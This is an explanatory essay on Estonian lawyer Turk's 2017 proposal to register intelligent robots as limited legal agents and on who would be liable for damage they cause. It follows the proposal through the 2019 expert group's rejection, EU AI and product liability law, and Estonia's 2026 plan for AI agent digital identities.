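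Another principle in the chapter is that the same rules should apply online and offline. People would hesitate to make a newspaper remove an article from its printed archive, the authors argue, so it should not have to delete the online copy merely because deletion is cheap and easy. This is a fair reply to that argument for deletion, but people who want an article removed usually have a better reason, which is that anyone can find the online copy by searching for a name, while few people will ever look through a bound volume in a library. Elsewhere in the chapter, the authors acknowledge that information spreads further online and is harder to get rid of.

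They also want laws to be neutral between technologies, so that new inventions don't make them obsolete. They criticise Estonia's Traffic Act for defining a delivery robot as a vehicle that moves "in contact with the ground", which would presumably exclude a robot that could hop or fly over a kerb.

Two headlines on Turk's TRINITI profile are about similar concerns. The March 2020 headline is a warning that phones give "Big Brother" too much power. The May 2022 headline is about lawyers advising the media to stay vigilant when the state starts drawing boundaries. Both may be general firm news, so neither is proof of what Turk herself said. All the news on the profile since May 2022 has been directory rankings.

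## What did her work on AI liability propose, and what became of it?

In October 2017 Turk and her co-authors proposed that Estonians should be able to register intelligent robots to make contracts on their behalf. A person or company would remain liable for whatever the robot did. The government considered a general law on AI for several years and then dropped the idea.

### From self-driving cars to robots

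The report began as an analysis of self-driving vehicles for the Government Office, which supports Estonia's prime minister and cabinet. It concerned levels 4 and 5 of the scale engineers use for automation. A level 4 car drives itself in all but exceptional conditions, while a level 5 car needs a human only to switch it on and choose the destination. TRINITI prepared the report, and Turk describes herself as a co-author in her Edinburgh slides.

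Roland Pihlakas (2018), in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist*, collected passages on liability from the report and reworded some of them. Under the law of the time, the driver of a self-driving car was responsible for the driving even when the car had full control. The passages show that, after receiving feedback, the authors widened the report from this problem to robots in general, so that the state would not need a new law for every new machine.

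They defined an intelligent robot as a device or technology that can operate without any human control, using information about its surroundings to choose its actions and assess their consequences. They also discussed software such as trading algorithms, which have no body beyond the server they run on. They did not consider a surgical robot autonomous, because a human takes part in its decisions.

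The authors set out four scenarios:

- **A robot-agent with limited capacity.** Once its owner had registered it, a robot would gain some ability to hold rights and duties, to make contracts, or both. It would be neither a thing nor a person, and the law would apply the rules for one or the other as needed.
- **A robot as a thing that conveys consent.** The robot would have no capacity of its own, but its keeper could agree to contracts through it.
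- **A robotics act without agency.** A separate law would define intelligent robots and set out the duties and liability of producers and keepers. Robots could not make contracts.
- **Changes for motor vehicles only.** Other robots would stay under the existing law.

Their main proposals combined the first two. A robot would remain a thing that people could buy, sell and rent, but it would become a robot-agent once registered. Parliament would also rewrite the rules on consent. A contract normally requires each side to express an intention to be bound, but when a robot orders supplies by itself, its owner may not know about the order. The authors wanted the owner's general consent to such purchases to be enough.

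### What a robot could buy

The authors borrowed three ways of limiting a robot's authority from the rules for people who cannot make some contracts alone, such as children and some adults under guardianship.

Under guardianship, the robot could make the types of contract on an approved list, and its keeper would handle the rest. Under consent, a transaction would be void unless the keeper agreed to it in advance or approved it afterwards. The "pocket money" rule would let the robot spend a set sum freely, as a child may spend an allowance. In each case, a public register would show the limits in real time, so sellers could check them before agreeing to a deal.

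In an invented example, a café owner registers a robot with a pocket-money limit of 500 euros, and it orders coffee for 450 euros. The contract is valid and the owner must pay, even if she would have preferred a different brand. If the robot then tries to buy a grinder for 700 euros, the contract would presumably be void unless she approved it, because the price is over the limit. The seller would have little reason to complain, since it had access to the register. But the register would need to show whether the limit applied to each purchase or to total spending, because under a total limit the coffee would have left the robot only 50 euros.

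A spending limit wouldn't limit damage, however. The same robot could start a fire that cost the café's neighbours 50,000 euros.

### Who pays for damage

The authors saw no reason to make the robot itself liable. They thought the law should treat its behaviour only as serving its keeper, so a victim would have to claim from a person or company.

For a self-driving car, this would usually be the keeper, under the strict liability that already applied to cars. The authors reasoned that people who use a car for their own benefit take on the risks of operating it, including automation failure. The keeper would be liable even if they could not have prevented the crash.

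Without strict liability, a pedestrian injured by a fully autonomous car might get nothing from the passenger or the insurer. Ordinary liability in Estonia depends on fault, as Liivak and Lahe (2018) explain in *Delictual Liability for Damage Caused by Fully Autonomous Vehicles*. The law presumes negligence, but someone who merely sat in the car could often disprove it, provided they had kept the software up to date and had not ignored known errors. A motor insurer has to pay only if the person it insures is liable.

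Some Estonian lawyers worried that strict liability would put people off buying self-driving cars, and suggested excluding it. Turk and her co-authors disagreed. They thought compulsory motor insurance would help people accept the risk. That insurance would not cover the keeper's own losses, so they recommended separate insurance for those.

The victim could also claim from the producer under product liability. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The authors accepted that even the most careful developer cannot rule out software errors, but still wanted the producer to pay for the resulting accidents. Poor instructions could also make a product defective, and the authors suggested that buyers might have to watch a training video before getting a self-driving car.

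Such a claim is hard to prove because the injured person must show the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A cyclist hit by a self-driving car would have to find a fault in software that she cannot inspect. If the car learns from experience, there may be no obvious programming error to find. The authors gave the example of a car that detects another vehicle at a junction and does not stop, because it has inferred from earlier trips that it has right of way.

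They considered a black box as one remedy, which would record what the car and its user were doing before a crash. They asked who would own the data and when a producer would have to hand it over. Until those questions were answered, the box would be of little use to the cyclist. Black boxes had also drawn criticism over privacy and the right not to incriminate oneself.

### Robots as legal persons

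In February 2017 the European Parliament had asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots. Turk and her co-authors were convinced that robots did not need personhood and would not in the foreseeable future. They argued that a robot, however intelligent, pursues a goal set by its producer or keeper, so in law it represents someone else. Even companies, which are legal persons, can act only through humans.

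The press blurred this position. Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* quoted TRINITI's objection that robot rights went "against Europe's humanist history of law", but its headline suggested that personhood was the main issue. Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots* described a draft law that would give "human" liabilities to all bots. Marten Kaevats, a digital adviser to the government, gave the same outlet a description closer to the report's, saying that an AI could buy and sell on its owner's behalf.

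Journalists caused some of the confusion, but so did Siim Sikkut, who was in charge of the government's IT strategy. He told Bloomberg that he saw advantages in raising AI to the same legal level as people and companies.

The first scenario was also confusing. Estonian civil law uses the word "person" for whoever can hold rights and duties, so a robot with even a little of this capacity is hard to distinguish from a limited kind of person, whatever the authors called it. The second scenario avoids the problem because the keeper makes the contract.

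### Turk's talks in 2019

Turk still placed liability on humans in 2019. In her Edinburgh slides, she attributes the intent behind an AI system's actions to its user, who is also accountable for and bound by those actions. She also lists engineers and those who deploy the system as responsible. She describes AI as acting on a human's account but puts a question mark after "as agents". She may have become less sure about robot-agents, or may just have wanted her audience to discuss them.

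Her Tartu talk on self-driving vehicles dealt more with insurance. Turk defined a vehicle's operator as the person or intelligent robot that starts the autonomous technology, much as the 2017 report had. This definition doesn't settle who pays when the operator is a robot, since a robot has no money. She also listed decisions that politicians had to make first, such as what a black box should record, how a car should show that it is driving itself, and how the police should communicate with it.

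She predicted that insurers would rely less on an owner's age, sex and address and more on data from the car's sensors, so that safe drivers would pay less. This suits cars that people still drive, but a fully self-driving car has no driver to reward, so the insurer has to judge the software. The 2017 report had raised the related problem that past accidents are a poor guide to the risk if the software learns from each one.

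That same year, Turk and Pild published their *Juridica* article on robots and AI in civil law, where the 2017 report had proposed its main changes.

### The case against a kratt law

At first the debate seemed to favour a general law on algorithms over separate rules for each sector. Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt Momentum* reported that opinion leaned this way a year into the debate. Some Estonian lawyers thought the country should settle its political and economic strategy for AI before its legal standards.

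In May 2019 a state expert group opposed both the general law and the robot-agent. Its chair, Sikkut, had spoken warmly of a new legal status for AI in 2017. Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) argued that kratts were human tools, which carried out human wishes even when they seemed to have a lot of freedom, and that giving them legal status would create an illusion of certainty without settling who was liable. The group also considered a central register premature and preferred open standards and information exchange. Pihlakas was on its legal working group, but the published list of members does not include Turk.

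Three members of the legal group, Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019), described their alternative in *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?"), published in an Estonian journal on legal language. They suggested a general rule that whatever a kratt does counts as the act of the person or company using it. A public body that used one could not escape liability by blaming the developer. Users of especially risky devices might have to pay even if they were not at fault, but they could recover some of the cost from a developer or manufacturer that had failed in its own duties. Insurance could cover the risk. Like the 2017 authors, they worried that consumers would be unable to prove their claims, and wanted a review of the burden of proof.

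Both proposals rejected personhood and kept a human or company liable. They differed most over contracts. In the invented example, the 2019 rule would treat the robot's order for the grinder as the café owner's own, so she would presumably owe the 700 euros. The 2017 register would have protected her, but sellers would have had to check it before each deal. Estonian companies were then using AI mostly for things like chatbots and image processing, so the simpler rule was probably enough, though the register makes more sense for software that spends money by itself.

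### From Estonian plans to EU law

The government still intended to change existing laws. In October 2019 it postponed letting self-driving vehicles into ordinary traffic until it had dealt with AI in general. The next plan, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus*, came from the Ministry of Justice in August 2020, but it concentrated on fundamental rights. It covered simple algorithms as well as self-learning ones, since both can do harm. One of its examples was a faulty Swedish system that had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In another, a Houston school operator had used an algorithm to dismiss teachers and could not explain in court how it worked.

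In 2021 the Commission set out to regulate AI across the EU, so Estonia's government gave up on a general law of its own and worked on the European one instead. Nyman-Metcalf, who had been a member of the 2019 legal group, gives this account in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*. She adds that the group's study had found the issues too varied for a single law and much of the technology too immature to regulate.

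The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, did not fill the gap that had concerned Turk. As Luik and Kinkar point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability* (2025), the Act does not deal with liability for damage. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to get evidence and prove causation, but it later withdrew the proposal.

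The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to provide some of this help. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can order a producer to disclose evidence if the victim has a plausible claim. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the victim may only have to show that the defect or link is likely. The court then presumes it, though the producer can try to rebut the presumption. These rules would help the cyclist in the earlier example a good deal.

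Hacking remains a hard case because, according to Luik and Kinkar, most legal systems would treat it as force majeure, an event outside the driver's control that can excuse even a driver who is strictly liable. The producer may also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available when the car went on sale. Luik and Kinkar, both practising lawyers, would therefore extend compulsory motor insurance to the new risks. They oppose separate compulsory policies for cyberattacks and product defects, which would confuse owners and leave gaps. Their proposal goes further than the 2017 authors' preference for insurance, because it would protect victims even where neither the keeper nor the producer is liable.

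Estonia took up the question of what software may do for its owner again in June 2026, when Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed a plan to give AI agents official digital identities, according to the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). Under the plan, people and companies could, for example, let an agent view data but not change it, or make payments only up to a certain amount. Others could check whom the agent represented and what it was allowed to do.

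This resembles the 2017 register with its spending limits, but the announcement does not mention the report, and there is no good evidence that the report led to it. Anyone who lets software spend money will want to set a limit. Michal also said it must be clear who is ultimately responsible for an agent's actions, but the announcement contains no rule on who would pay if an agent caused damage.
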